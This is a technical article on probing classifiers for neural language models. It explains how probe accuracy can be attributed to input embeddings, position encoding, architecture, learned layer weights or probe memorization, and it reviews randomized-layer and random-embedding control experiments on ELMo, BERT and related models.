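# Where does probe accuracy come from? Separating the contributions of embeddings, position, architecture and learned weights

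## What is a probe reading, and which parts of the model could its accuracy come from?

A neural language model represents each word of a sentence as a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more, and recomputes that vector many times between input and output. Training sets the numbers, and no programmer assigns them meanings. Researchers use probes to find out what information the vectors carry. A probe is a small model that learns to predict one property, such as a word's part of speech, from the vectors. It is a classifier, or a regressor if the property is a quantity. The language model is frozen while the probe learns, meaning its own weights no longer change. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to 2015 work on word vectors. ELMo and BERT, two language models from 2018, later became its standard subjects.

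A probe can predict a property well on sentences it has not seen for several reasons, and only some of them involve anything the model learned. Yet researchers usually conclude from a good score that the model has learned the property.

The past and present forms of the English verb "read" are spelled the same but pronounced differently. In *Improving homograph disambiguation with supervised machine learning*, Gorman, Mazovetskiy and Nikolaev collected roughly 100 Wikipedia sentences for each of 163 words with two pronunciations like this, and annotators marked which pronunciation each sentence called for. Nicolis and Klimkov built on that data set in *Homograph disambiguation with contextual word embeddings for TTS systems*. They ran each sentence through BERT, kept only the vector for the ambiguous word and fitted a logistic regression to it, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers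 in the vector and converts it into a probability. For "read" they had 52 training sentences in the past tense and 60 in the present. One of their classifiers gave "I read a book", which could be either tense, a 63.52% chance of being past tense. They wanted a speech synthesizer to pronounce the word correctly, but their setup is that of a probe. The classifier receives one vector and none of the surrounding words, so any information about tense it gets from the rest of the sentence must already be in that vector.

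### From the sentence to the probed vector

A model given "Yesterday I read a book" first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector called an input embedding. BERT looks this vector up in a table, while ELMo computes it from the word's letters. Either way, the result depends only on the token, so "read" starts with the same vector in every sentence. These vectors make up layer 0. A probe trained only on them is called a lexical baseline. *What do you learn from context* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) includes one for each of its models. For "read", a lexical baseline can do no better than always answering with the more frequent tense.

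The layers above layer 0 are contextual, meaning they mix information between tokens. ELMo's are LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process the sentence one token at a time and update a running state at each step. ELMo stacks two such layers and runs each in both directions, so the vector for "read" can reflect the words on either side of it. BERT is a transformer with 12 or 24 layers, depending on the version. Each layer uses attention to compute a weighted average of the whole sentence's vectors for every token in parallel. A feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately.

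LSTMs and transformers handle word order differently. An LSTM takes in word order by reading the words in sequence. ELMo's layer 0 has no position information, as Hewitt and Manning (2019) point out in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, and only the LSTM layers add it. Attention of the kind BERT uses treats the sentence as an unordered collection, so if the tokens are shuffled, each one receives the same mixture as before. A transformer therefore needs a position encoding, a signal that marks each token's place in the sequence. In the classic design, this is a vector that the model adds to the token's embedding before the first layer, as the blog post *The Additivity of the Residual Stream* describes. Many newer transformers apply the signal inside the attention step instead.

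A transformer layer also does not overwrite its input. It adds its own output to the input, through what engineers call a residual connection. Write *e* for a token's embedding, *p* for its position vector and *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on for whatever each layer computes. The vector after *L* layers is then

*h*_L = *e* + *p* + *f*₁(*h*₀) + *f*₂(*h*₁) + … + *f*_L(*h*_{L−1}), where *h*₀ = *e* + *p*.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) builds its analysis of transformers around this running sum, the "residual stream". BERT rescales the sum after each addition, so the embedding survives in rescaled form. Even if every weight in every layer is replaced with a random number, the term *e* is still in the sum, and a probe on the top layer may be able to pick it out from the random terms. A plain LSTM layer has no such bypass around its weights, so the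 embedding must pass through them.

### Five possible sources of one score

If a probe predicts tense from the vector for "read" with high accuracy, that accuracy could come from the probe itself. The training set above has 112 sentences, and BERT's vectors have 768 or 1,024 numbers. With fewer points than dimensions, a linear classifier can nearly always separate the points perfectly, even if the labels are random. Testing on new sentences catches this overfitting, but it doesn't catch a probe that memorizes facts about individual words, because the same words appear in the test sentences. In part-of-speech tagging, a probe that can recognize the word "dog" in a vector only needs to remember that "dog" was a noun in training.

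Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, use a control task to measure how much the probe itself contributes to accuracy. They give each word type (distinct word) one random label, shared by all its occurrences, and train the same kind of probe to predict it. A linear probe on ELMo's first contextual layer scored 97.2% on real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on the random labels. Control-task accuracy also depends on the vectors the probe reads, since *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that it drops substantially when the model's weights are random.

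A probe's accuracy could also come from the input embeddings. *Spying on your neighbors* (2020) probed for past versus present tense with verbs such as "betrayed", whose ending shows the tense. For such verbs, a probe may need only the verb's embedding. The embedding of "read" doesn't distinguish the two tenses, but the embedding of "yesterday" can help if some information from it reaches the vector for "read".

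Position is a third possible source of accuracy. A "read" at the start of a sentence is often a command, and commands take the present form. Position is a weak clue to tense but a strong clue to syntax, since many English words attach to the word next to them.

The architecture carries information about "yesterday" into the vector for "read". Even with random weights, an LSTM or an attention layer mixes the vectors of neighboring tokens, and a probe with enough labeled data may learn to undo part of this mixing. When people say that a model "encodes" tense, they usually have in mind only the last candidate, the learned weights of the contextual layers. On that account, training has produced layers that pick out "yesterday" as relevant and write the tense into the vector for "read" in an easily usable form.

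Any of the five can produce the same accuracy. Belinkov formalizes this by writing probing performance as a function of the probe, the probe's data, the model, and the model's training data. A single score is not enough to tell how much any one of them contributed. It also does not show that the model uses the property, since the probe is trained separately from the model and the model's own task plays no part in the probe's score.

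### Replacing one part and keeping the rest

Researchers separate these sources by changing only one part of the model and probing again. A three-character code describes the input embeddings, position encoding and contextual layers of each variant, in that order. T means the part is the same as in the trained model, R means it has been replaced with random values, and 0 means it has been removed. For example, TTR has trained embeddings, the normal position encoding and random contextual layers. An LSTM has no position encoding, so its code has a dash in the middle.

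| Design | Embeddings | Position encoding | Contextual layers | What a probe can still draw on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained model | T | T | T | All five sources |
| Random-layer model | T | T | R | Everything except learned contextual weights |
| Random-embedding model | R | T | T | Everything except what the embeddings learned |
| Fully random model | R | R | R | The probe's own data, token identity, architecture |
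| Position removed | T | 0 | T | Everything except the explicit position signal |
| One layer reset | T | T | T, except one layer at R | Everything except what that layer learned |

"Token identity" is in the fourth row because a probe can learn to recognize a word like "read" even from a random embedding, if the word always gets the same vector. In the same code, the lexical baseline is T00.

Tenney and colleagues built a random-layer ELMo (T–R) by replacing every weight above layer 0 with random matrices. Hewitt and Manning got a similar variant by running an untrained LSTM layer over ELMo's embeddings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false positives in interpretability research, stresses that different randomizations answer different questions and that researchers should report which one they chose. The three-letter code makes that choice explicit.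 TTT and TTR differ in one letter, so the gap between their scores reflects what the trained layer weights add when the embeddings are trained too. TTT and RRR differ in all three, so the gap between their scores reflects the overall effect of training and can't be traced to one component.

Two things complicate reading the table. First, BERT has a learned table of position vectors (the middle column) as well as a table of token embeddings, so an experimenter who re-draws "the embeddings" may re-draw both (RRT) or only the token embeddings (RTT). Second, some variants give trained layers inputs unrelated to the ones they adapted to. This happens in RTT, and to every layer above one that has been reset. A low score in such a variant could mean that the randomized part held the information, or equally that the remaining parts cannot work without it.

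Researchers normally train a new probe for each variant of the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, for example, compares a sentiment probe on BERT with probes trained separately on 100 randomly re-initialized copies of the model. Refitting the probe in this way tests whether a probe of that kind can recover the property from the variant's vectors. Reusing the probe fitted on the intact model instead tests whether the property is still encoded where it was before the model was altered.

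A probe trained on the original vectors can fail on altered vectors even when the alteration removes no information. Suppose the alteration rotates every vector in the same way, so that *h* becomes *Qh* for some rotation matrix *Q*. A linear probe scores a vector by the product *w·h*. On the rotated vectors, the old probe computes *w·Qh*, which may be little better than a guess. A new probe can learn the weights *Qw*, and since *Qw·Qh* equals *w·h*, it recovers the old accuracy exactly.

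Refitting also matters when researchers compare the probes themselves. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) fits a separate probe at each of 28 layers, once for a base model and once for the same model after further training with reinforcement learning, and shares no parameters between them. If the two sets of probe weights point in similar directions, the similarity must come from the models rather than from shared probe parameters.

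### Floors, and a score for syntax

A probe's gain is the difference between its score and a baseline score, called the floor. The simplest floor is the accuracy of always guessing the majority class. In the training set for "read", always answering "present" is right on 60 of 112 sentences, or 53.6%, so a probe at 60% would have achieved very little. Other possible floors are the scores of a probe with shuffled labels, the lexical baseline, or one of the randomized variants in the table.

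What a probe's accuracy shows about a layer can depend heavily on the baseline it is compared with. In one emotion-classification task in *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), chance accuracy is 10.0%, a probe trained on shuffled labels gets 10.6%, a probe on the token embeddings gets 54.5%, and a probe on layer 11 gets 63.6%. The layer-11 probe is 53 percentage points above the shuffled-label baseline but only about 9 above the embeddings, and these gaps support very different claims about what layer 11 contributes. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes subtracting a baseline's score from the probe's score as a common strategy. In its summary of the literature, *Excess Separability* (2026) states that probe accuracy is meaningful only relative to a declared control.

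Most probing scores are percentages of correct labels, but syntax often needs a different measure. A dependency tree links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. In "I read a book", the links, or edges, connect "I" to "read", "book" to "read", and "a" to "book". Hewitt and Manning's structural probe learns a linear transformation of the vectors under which the squared distance between two words approximates the number of edges between them in the tree. It then reconstructs the tree by connecting all the words with the set of links that has the smallest total distance (the minimum spanning tree). The undirected unlabeled attachment score (UUAS) is the percentage of true edges that appear in this reconstruction. It ignores which word depends on which ("undirected") and the type of relation ("unlabeled").

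Suppose a probe uses only word order and links each word to the next. In "I read a book" it correctly links "I"–"read" and "a"–"book" but wrongly links "read"–"a", so its UUAS is two out of three, or 67%. This rule does worse on longer sentences. It scores 48.9% on Hewitt and Manning's test set of newspaper English, with punctuation left out, and a probe should be able to match that score using any vectors that encode word positions. This position-only baseline is therefore a much more demanding minimum for UUAS than zero.

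The score also depends on how one averages. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) pools all edges in the data set and divides the number recovered by the total, so that short sentences do not get extra weight. If the chain found 2 of 3 edges in one sentence and 10 of 20 in another, the pooled score would be 12 out of 23, or 52%, whereas the average of the two sentence scores would be 58%.

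## How well do probes do on pretrained embeddings passed through random layers?

A random-layer model has trained embeddings with random layers above them. If a probe scores nearly as well on this model as on the fully trained one, training the layers added little that the probe could use. If it scores no better on the random-layer model than the lexical baseline, the trained model's whole gain over that baseline depends on what the layers learned. Most results fall between the two, and one falls below the lexical baseline. The best-known experiments date from 2018 to 2023 and use ELMo, BERT and BERT's multilingual relatives, which are several generations old.

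### ELMo with random layers, and a window of one word

Tenney and colleagues used orthonormal matrices for the random weights of their random-layer ELMo. Multiplying a vector by a square orthonormal matrix rotates or reflects it without changing its length, so the multiplication discards no information.

The study probed this model on ten data sets, from part-of-speech tagging to coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing). The probe receives vectors only for the words it has to label, such as a verb and its subject when it has to name the relation between them. Scores are F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. The lexical baseline averages 75.4 and the fully trained ELMo 84.4, a gap of about 9 points. The random layers clearly improved on the lexical baseline, but they account for less than 3 points of the gap, while the learned weights account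 for over 70% of it.

Tenney and colleagues also extended the lexical baseline with a small convolutional layer, which combines each word's layer-0 vector with those of its nearest neighbors before the probe reads it. This closed 72% of the gap between the lexical baseline and the full ELMo with one neighbor on each side, and 79% with two. In "Yesterday I read a book", the smaller window adds only "I" and "a" to "read", while the larger one also adds "Yesterday", which shows the tense.

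Random layers close less than 30% of the gap between the 75.4 scored by ELMo's embeddings and the 84.4 scored by full ELMo, so learned weights account for over 70% of what ELMo adds to its embeddings. A layer that sees one word on each side, and has no pretrained weights of its own, closes 72% of the same gap. These results are compatible because they come from two separate substitutes for ELMo's trained layers, so the 70% and 72% need not add up to 100%.

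The window scores higher because its weights are trained on the labels together with the probe. For part of speech, it trains on about two million labeled words, so it can learn that a preceding "the" matters and a following comma usually doesn't. The random LSTM mixes the same neighbors and more distant words into the vector, but its weights were fixed before anyone chose a task, so the probe has to extract the useful neighbor from the mixture. The vectors may therefore contain the neighbors' information despite the random layers' low score. ELMo's layers did learn something even though the window scores high, because they were trained on unlabeled text and still provide, in a form the probe can use, much of what the window needs labels to find.

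The information the window misses is mostly long-range. On dependency labeling, which names the grammatical relation between two words, the scores of the window and the random layers fall quickly as the words move apart, while the fully trained ELMo loses only 7 points between adjacent words and words with eight tokens between them. On constituent labeling (whether a phrase is a noun phrase, a verb phrase and so on), the window of two words matches the full ELMo, but it falls well short on coreference and the more semantic tasks.

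Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, repeated the random-layer experiment on seven of these tasks and reported accuracy for each layer separately. The random layers' share of the gain on each task, calculated below from those accuracies, is the gain from layer 0 to the first random layer divided by the gain from layer 0 to the first trained layer.

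| Task | Layer 0 | Random layer 1 | Trained layer 1 | Random layer's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 | 68% |
| Constituents | 75.9 | 77.6 | 86.4 | 16% |
| Dependencies | 80.9 | 90.3 | 94.0 | 72% |
| Named entities | 92.3 | 93.5 | 95.0 | 44% |
| Semantic roles | 81.1 | 84.4 | 91.9 | 31% |
| Coreference | 89.9 | 90.7 | 92.9 | 27% |
| Relations between nouns | 55.8 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 69% |

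Averaged over the seven tasks, the random layer accounts for 4.9 of 9.4 points, or about half. For the same design, Tenney and colleagues' result implies less than 30%. The two studies scored their probes differently. Tenney and colleagues' probe makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each label, while Voita and Titov's chooses one label. Voita and Titov also left out three data sets on which even the trained layers add little. Neither figure refutes the other, but a share that varies this much with the scoring method is not a fixed property of ELMo.

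On constituent labeling, the trained two-word window matched the full ELMo, so most of the useful context is close by. Random layers have access to the same neighbors but provide only 16% of the gain.

Voita and Titov argue that accuracy doesn't show how hard it is to extract the labels from the vectors. They instead count the bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who already has the vectors. In one version, the online code, a probe learns from the first 0.1% of the labels and is used to encode the next batch. It then learns from that batch as well, and the process repeats until all the labels are encoded. A probe that learns from few examples produces a shorter code. Compression is the length of a code that treats every label as equally likely, divided by the length of the online code.

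For part of speech, compression is 24.5 with layer 0, 38.5 with the first random layer and 58.8 with the first trained layer. The random layer provides 41% of the gain in compression, compared with 68% of the gain in accuracy, and its share of the compression gain is below half on all seven tasks. On coreference, the random layer raises accuracy from 89.9% to 90.7% but lengthens the code from 60 to 65 kilobits. Vectors from a random layer do contain extra context, but the probe needs many examples to use it.

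### Syntax trees, counted from two floors

Tenney and colleagues' probe reads a learned weighted sum of ELMo's three layers, including layer 0, so random layers can add to the embeddings but are unlikely to obscure them. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe instead reads only the output of an untrained LSTM layer, which is bidirectional and the same size as ELMo's. They call this baseline Proj0.

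Their scores for recovering dependency trees, in UUAS, are as follows:

| Vectors or rule | UUAS |
|---|---|
| ELMo's layer 0 | 26.8 |
| Chain that links each word to the next | 48.9 |
| Decay0 | 51.7 |
| Proj0 (random LSTM on layer 0) | 59.8 |
| ELMo's first trained layer | 77.0 |

Decay0 has no parameters. It replaces each word's vector with a weighted average of all the layer-0 vectors in the sentence, with the weight halving for each step of distance from the word. This gives neighboring words similar vectors, which is enough to beat the chain by 2.8 points.

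The share of the improvement that an untrained layer supplies depends on the baseline subtracted from the same two scores. Measured from layer 0, the trained layer gains 77.0 − 26.8 = 50.2 points and the random LSTM gains 59.8 − 26.8 = 33.0, a share of 66%. Measured from the chain, the gains are 28.1 and 10.9 points, a share of 39%. Measured from Decay0, the share is 32%.

The chain is a better baseline than layer 0 because layer 0 doesn't contain word order. Two occurrences of "the" in a sentence have identical layer-0 vectors, so no probe can tell which belongs with which noun. Any layer that processes the words in sequence, trained or not, adds word order. Hewitt and Manning found that the trees their probe built from Proj0 were mostly simple departures from the chain. The random LSTM beats layer 0 by 33 points, but 22 of those only bring it up to the chain's score.

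Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe to predict each word's depth in the parse tree, and checked how often it identified the root, which is usually the main verb. The chain, which makes the first word the root, is right in 2.9% of sentences. Layer 0 is right in 54.3%, since a word's own embedding gives a good hint that it is a verb. Proj0, the random LSTM, reaches 64.4%, and ELMo's first trained layer reaches 86.5%. The random LSTM therefore accounts for 31% of the trained layer's gain over layer 0, but 74% of its gain over the chain. Layer 0 is the stricter floor for roots, whereas the chain is stricter for links between words, where position is the stronger clue.

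The trained layer scores 17.2 points above Proj0 for links and 22.1 for roots. These gaps don't depend on the floor, and they reflect what training the LSTM added, given these embeddings and this probe.

### When random layers score below the embeddings

In both ELMo experiments, probes scored higher with random layers than on the embeddings alone. Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023), in *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*, got a different result with transformers. They built 247 tasks in 42 languages, each asking for one grammatical feature of one word in a sentence, such as case, gender, number or tense. In one of their examples, "I read your letter yesterday", the probe has to label "read" as past. They probed multilingual BERT (mBERT) and XLM-RoBERTa, a similar model trained on more text. For each, they compared the trained model with a random-layer version, a fully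 random version and the majority class. The table below also includes their scores for a probe on the trained embedding layer alone, from a separate experiment on the same tasks.

| Model or baseline | mBERT | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 90.4 | 91.8 |
| Trained embedding layer alone | 80 | 82.2 |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | 73.5 | 74.7 |
| Fully random | 67.0 | 70.1 |
| Majority class | 41.0 | 41.0 |

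Probes score lower on pretrained embeddings passed through random layers than on the embeddings alone, by 6.5 points for mBERT and 7.5 points for XLM-RoBERTa. Taken at face value, these drops mean that random transformer layers destroy some of the information in the embeddings.

This would be surprising, because the probe has direct access to the embeddings. Acs and colleagues' probe reads a weighted sum of thirteen vectors, one from each of the 12 transformer layers and one from the embedding layer, and it learns the weights. If it put all the weight on the embedding layer, it would read the same vector as the probe that scored 80%. The residual connections also carry the embedding up through every layer, so the information is still available, but the probe fails to make full use of it.

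The most likely cause is the small amount of training data. Each task has 2,000 training examples, while most of Tenney and colleagues' tasks have hundreds of thousands or millions. The twelve random layers add their output to the embedding in the same 768 numbers, and a probe trained on so few examples may not learn to reduce their influence. The learned layer weights could be used to check this. If the probe left substantial weight on the random layers, the lost points reflect the noise those layers add rather than a loss of information.

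Random transformer layers may also be less useful to probes than random LSTM layers. With BERT's standard small initial weights, a random attention layer attends almost equally to every word, so each token receives roughly the average of the whole sentence. A random LSTM passes its state from word to word, so a token's immediate neighbors affect its vector more than distant words do, and those neighbors are the context that matters for most of the tasks above.

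Acs and colleagues describe the result differently. They write that the random models match the accuracy of the probes on their embedding layers, and conclude that random models rely mostly on word identity. Their numbers support the match only loosely, since 73.5 and 80 differ by more than mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa do in any row of the table. The statement fits better if it refers to the fully random models, whose embedding layers are random too. Masking the neighboring words or shuffling the sentence changes the random models' scores by less than 1 point, which also supports the conclusion about word identity.

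A small LSTM that reads the sentence letter by letter and is trained only on the same 2,000 examples averages 85.0%, more than 10 points above either random-layer model. The random-layer scores therefore don't show how much a classifier could learn from the probe's data alone. Acs and colleagues did not test the opposite pairing, trained layers on random embeddings, which limits any attempt to divide the scores in the table among their sources.

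### What the probe memorizes

The fully random models beat the majority class by 26 points or more, even though none of their weights were trained. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) had already explained how this can happen. Each word has a fixed random vector, so a probe can memorize a label for each word. In that paper, a probe on random embeddings tags parts of speech with 90.2% accuracy, almost the same as giving each word its most frequent tag in the training data (89.9%).

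Random LSTM layers mix information about neighboring words into each word's vector, so a probe can memorize the tags that go with combinations such as "the, then this word, then of" as well as with single words. Zhang and Bowman gave a probe the vector of one word and asked it to name another word a fixed number of positions away, out of about a thousand moderately common words. Probes on untrained LSTMs did better than probes on any of the trained ones, which included language models and translation models. Training makes an LSTM keep the information that helps with its own task and drop the rest, while random weights don't favor one kind of information over another.

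Memorization of this kind needs many examples, so Zhang and Bowman reduced the probe's training data. They tested part-of-speech tagging and a harder task, supertagging, which has 1,327 labels that describe how each word combines with the words around it. All the weights in their untrained model are random, including the embeddings.

| Task and share of the probe's training data | Most frequent tag per word | Random LSTM, layer 1 | Best trained language model |
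|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, all data | 89.9 | 93.7 | 97.0 |
| Part of speech, 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertags, all data | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| Supertags, 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 |

When the probe is trained on all the data, the random LSTM accounts for 64% of the gain over the most-frequent-tag baseline on supertags. With 1% of the data, it scores below the baseline, while the trained model loses only 9 points. Changing only the size of the probe's training set can therefore change whether the architecture seems to explain most of the gain or none of it. This pattern fits Voita and Titov's code lengths, which are shorter when a probe predicts well after few examples.

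Memorization also helps to explain the fully random scores in Acs and colleagues' table, even though no target word appears in both their training and test examples. mBERT splits the words they probe into 3.1 pieces on average, and the probe nearly always reads the last piece. In many languages that piece is an ending that marks case, number or tense, and the same endings recur on new words. A probe can memorize endings from random vectors as easily as it memorizes words. Trained embeddings help further, probably because pieces with similar uses have similar vectors, so the probe can also guess the label of an ending that was rare in training.

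Standard test sets offer far more room for memorization. In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) examined 17 data sets of the kind Tenney and colleagues used. They counted the test items that also appear in the training data and always have the same label there. These items make up 98.06% of the OntoNotes part-of-speech test set and 3.35% of the test set for relations between nouns. They then removed these items and compared top-layer probes on BERT and RoBERTa with probes on randomly initialized copies.

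Before the removal, a probe with one hidden layer scored about 97% on the trained BERT and about 80% on the random one on the OntoNotes part-of-speech data. Afterward it scored 83.0% and 28.0%, so the gap grew from 17 points to 55. The random model's score fell by a larger proportion than the trained model's on 11 of the 17 data sets. Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that much of the apparent similarity between random and trained models comes from the test sets. They also argue that, on large data sets, an ordinary probe on filtered data shows the difference well enough that measures such as Voita and Titov's are unnecessary.

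The wider gap should be interpreted with care because the filter removes exactly the items that a lookup table gets right, so a model that relies on lookup has to do worse on the rest. The rest are also an unusual sample of about 4,100 of the 212,121 part-of-speech test items, all of them words that are new or that had more than one tag in training. The filtered score is a good test of whether a model handles such words, but it isn't a corrected estimate of accuracy on ordinary text.

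Filtering doesn't always widen the gap between trained and random models, either. On the task of predicting whether two words are directly linked in the dependency tree, the gap for BERT on web text was about 7 points both before and after filtering. With a linear probe on newspaper text, the random RoBERTa scored slightly higher than the trained one, 64.2% against 63.9%.

Relations between nouns are a useful check on the role of the embeddings, because memorization of repeated items contributes almost nothing to accuracy on this task. With the same one-hidden-layer probe, Ray Choudhury and Kalra's random BERT gets 26.0% on the filtered data and the trained one gets 65.0%. Voita and Titov's random-layer ELMo got 69.1% on the same task. The models and probes differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the biggest difference is that ELMo's embeddings were trained, and they score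 55.8% on their own. A fully random control and a random-layer control can therefore give opposite impressions of the same task. When the embeddings are already good, only the random-layer control helps show what the layers learned.

### Training the embeddings around random layers

In all the random-layer experiments so far, the embeddings had adapted during training to layers that were later replaced with random ones. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, instead froze a transformer's layers at their random starting values and trained only the embeddings, including the position vectors, and the output matrix that turns the final vectors into predictions. The embeddings could then adapt to the particular random layers above them.

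With two random layers, trained embeddings and vectors of 1,024 numbers, Zhong and Andreas's model reached 100% test accuracy on all four of their algorithmic tasks, including addition modulo 199 and finding the value that had followed a given marker earlier in the input. On the marker task, its attention patterns resembled those of fully trained models, with one layer linking each value to its marker and the next linking the question to the right value. Zhong and Andreas call the mechanism subspace selection, in which the trained embeddings steer the vectors into a small part of the space where the random layers happen to compute the right result.

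Training only the output matrix of a random model is close to training a probe on it. On modular addition, this scored 47.9% on the training examples and 0.4% on new ones, which is no better than guessing among 199 answers. The output matrix had memorized about half of the training sums and learned nothing about addition. The same random layers gave perfect answers when the embeddings were trained too. So a poor probe score on a random model shows only that its layers are useless with those embeddings, and they may still work with others.

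The random-layer scores for ELMo and mBERT therefore probably understate what random layers could do with embeddings made for them. The comparison still measures what it was designed to measure, which is how much the trained layers add to the model's actual embeddings, but it is a poor measure of how much an architecture could contribute in principle.

Random transformers do much worse than fully trained ones in some settings. When Zhong and Andreas shrank the vectors to 16 numbers, the random transformer's accuracy on modular addition fell to 1.3%, compared with 97.2% for a fully trained model of that size. In a test of pure memorization with vectors of 128 numbers, the random transformer stored 4.5% of the arbitrary associations and the fully trained one stored 80.5%. On a corpus of simple children's stories, random transformers produced grammatical but mostly nonsensical text and needed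 much larger vectors than trained ones to reach the same loss. Language requires many stored associations, and an ordinary model holds many of them in its layers.

### Random controls on current decoder models

Acs and colleagues' table compares probe scores for a trained model, a version with random layers and the embeddings alone. No similar table appears to exist for today's large language models, which are decoder-only transformers that predict each token from the ones before it. The nearest recent experiments randomize the whole model or measure something other than grammar.

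*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for interpretable features directly in the dimensions of a model's vectors, without training a probe, and runs the same search on randomly initialized copies. It scores them by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Qwen 3.5-4B scores 0.801 trained and 0.608 random, Gemma 3-4B 0.763 and 0.603, and Mistral 7B 0.844 and 0.679. The random copies' margin over chance is therefore 36% to 52% of the trained models' margin. The paper attributes this margin to similarity between input embeddings that passes through the random layers. It is largest for Mistral, which has the smallest vocabulary (32,000 tokens). However, the search found no usable features in the random Qwen or Gemma, and the one it found without supervision in the random Mistral responded to an incoherent set of tokens.

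*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) studies probes that detect whether a model has memorized a passage. The average effect across the layers of Pythia-70M, a small decoder model, is 0.323 after training and 0.188 in a randomly initialized copy, or 58% as much. However, the effect is distributed very differently across the layers of the two models. In the random copy it peaks at 0.327 after the first layer and falls to −0.042 by the sixth. In the trained model it peaks at 0.643 after the fourth and is still 0.241 after the sixth. Comparing the models only at the first layer would therefore suggest a much larger role for the architecture than comparing them at the fourth.

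Sentiment probes have the same weakness as grammar probes. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a simple probe predicts sentiment better than chance using vectors from a fully random BERT, averaged over each of 300 film-review sentences. The position paper treats this as an easy case and argues that the harder cases are effects that are large compared with chance but not compared with a randomized network.

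Current work still pairs trained embeddings with random layers. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) does this in its untrained comparison runs, on architectures that include Qwen 3.5. It keeps the trained input embeddings and final normalization and draws every parameter inside the transformer blocks at random. Probing the vectors from such runs, alongside a lexical baseline, would repeat Tenney and colleagues' comparison on models seven years newer.

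## What happens when the layers are pretrained and the embeddings are random?

The reverse experiment (RTT in the three-letter code) keeps the pretrained contextual layers and replaces the embedding table with random vectors, one per vocabulary token. If a probe still scored well on such a model, its information would have to come from somewhere other than the learned embeddings. Few researchers have tried this, and no study appears to report ordinary probe accuracy for such a model on a property like tense or part of speech. The closest published experiment concerns facts rather than grammar.

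### Why a low score is hard to interpret

Pretrained layers are adapted to the embeddings they were trained with, and random embeddings have none of the same structure. For example, to link "read" to "yesterday", an attention layer multiplies the vector for "read" by one learned matrix to get a query, and the vector for "yesterday" by another to get a key. The product of query and key determines how much of "yesterday" goes into the vector for "read". If training gave time words such as "yesterday" and "ago" a large component in one direction, and produced a key matrix that picks out that direction, the layer gives "yesterday" more weight than "book". With random embeddings, each word's component in that direction is random, so "book" is as likely as "yesterday" to have the larger one. The layer's weights are unchanged and would still work with the original embeddings, but the probe's accuracy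 falls because the layer now collects information from the wrong words.

A low score for RTT may therefore mean that the learned layers contribute little to tense, or only that they can't process the vectors they received. A high score may come from the probe memorizing words, which it can do from fixed random vectors. The probe can also do this with the fully random model, so comparing the two models helps. If RTT scores higher, the learned layers do something useful even with vectors they weren't trained on, though the gap probably understates what they do in the intact model.

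Layers can learn to work with random embeddings if they train on them, but they have no chance to do so when the embedding table is swapped after training. *An Exploration of Word Embedding Initialization in Deep-Learning Tasks* (2017) trained networks from the start on embeddings that stayed fixed at random values. With values of unit variance, the part-of-speech tagger reached 87.1%, against 88.4% with fixed word2vec embeddings, a widely used pretrained set. Accuracy at finding a word's dictionary form was 94.0% with the random embeddings and 94.1% with word2vec. Tagging accuracy depended heavily on the scale of the random values, falling to 47.3% with much larger values and 63.2% with much smaller ones.

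### Asking BERT for facts after resetting its embeddings

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, measured how many facts they could get out of BERT by having it fill in a blank, for example after "Dante was born in". Their test set, LAMA, has 34,039 facts of 41 kinds, or relations, such as place of birth and manufacturer. BERT's answers depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, so researchers train the prompt on other facts of the same kind. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, searches the vocabulary for the five tokens that work best. Zhong and colleagues' method, OptiPrompt, trains the prompt's vectors directly, and these need not correspond to any word. Handwritten prompts get 31.1% of the facts right, AutoPrompt 42.2% and OptiPrompt 48.6%.

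BERT stays frozen throughout, so the prompt acts as a probe. Like other probes, it can learn answers from its own training data. "Antarctica" is the right answer to 72% of the questions about continents, and the name "Chevrolet Impala" includes the manufacturer. A simple classifier that only counts which words in a name go with which answers gets 24.6% of LAMA right without a language model.

Zhong and colleagues ran two controls to test whether prompts exploit such patterns. The Random Model control resets all of BERT's weights to random values (RRR). The Random Embeddings control resets only the token embeddings (RTT), but this also affects the output. BERT fills a blank by comparing the final vector at that position with the embedding of every word in its vocabulary, using the same embedding table as for its input. Even if the layers computed exactly the vector that used to stand for "Florence",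 BERT would now compare it with random vectors. A tense probe would avoid the output problem because it trains its own output weights.

The scores for the two random models below were calculated by averaging the paper's results across relations. The last row is for BERT models in which all the weights are trained further on the same facts, with no separate prompt to learn.

| Method | Trained BERT | Random embeddings | Fully random |
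|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | 42.2 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6 | 20.3 | 16.6 |
| Training all the weights | – | 25.8 | 21.0 |

AutoPrompt gets nothing right on the fully random model, but its prompts for the trained BERT show that it does learn from its training data. One of them, for the positions that people held, contains the words "explorers voting municipal" and makes BERT answer "bishop" for every person in the test. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the search is harder in a random model. A control score of zero can therefore mean that the method failed on the control rather than that there was nothing for it to exploit.

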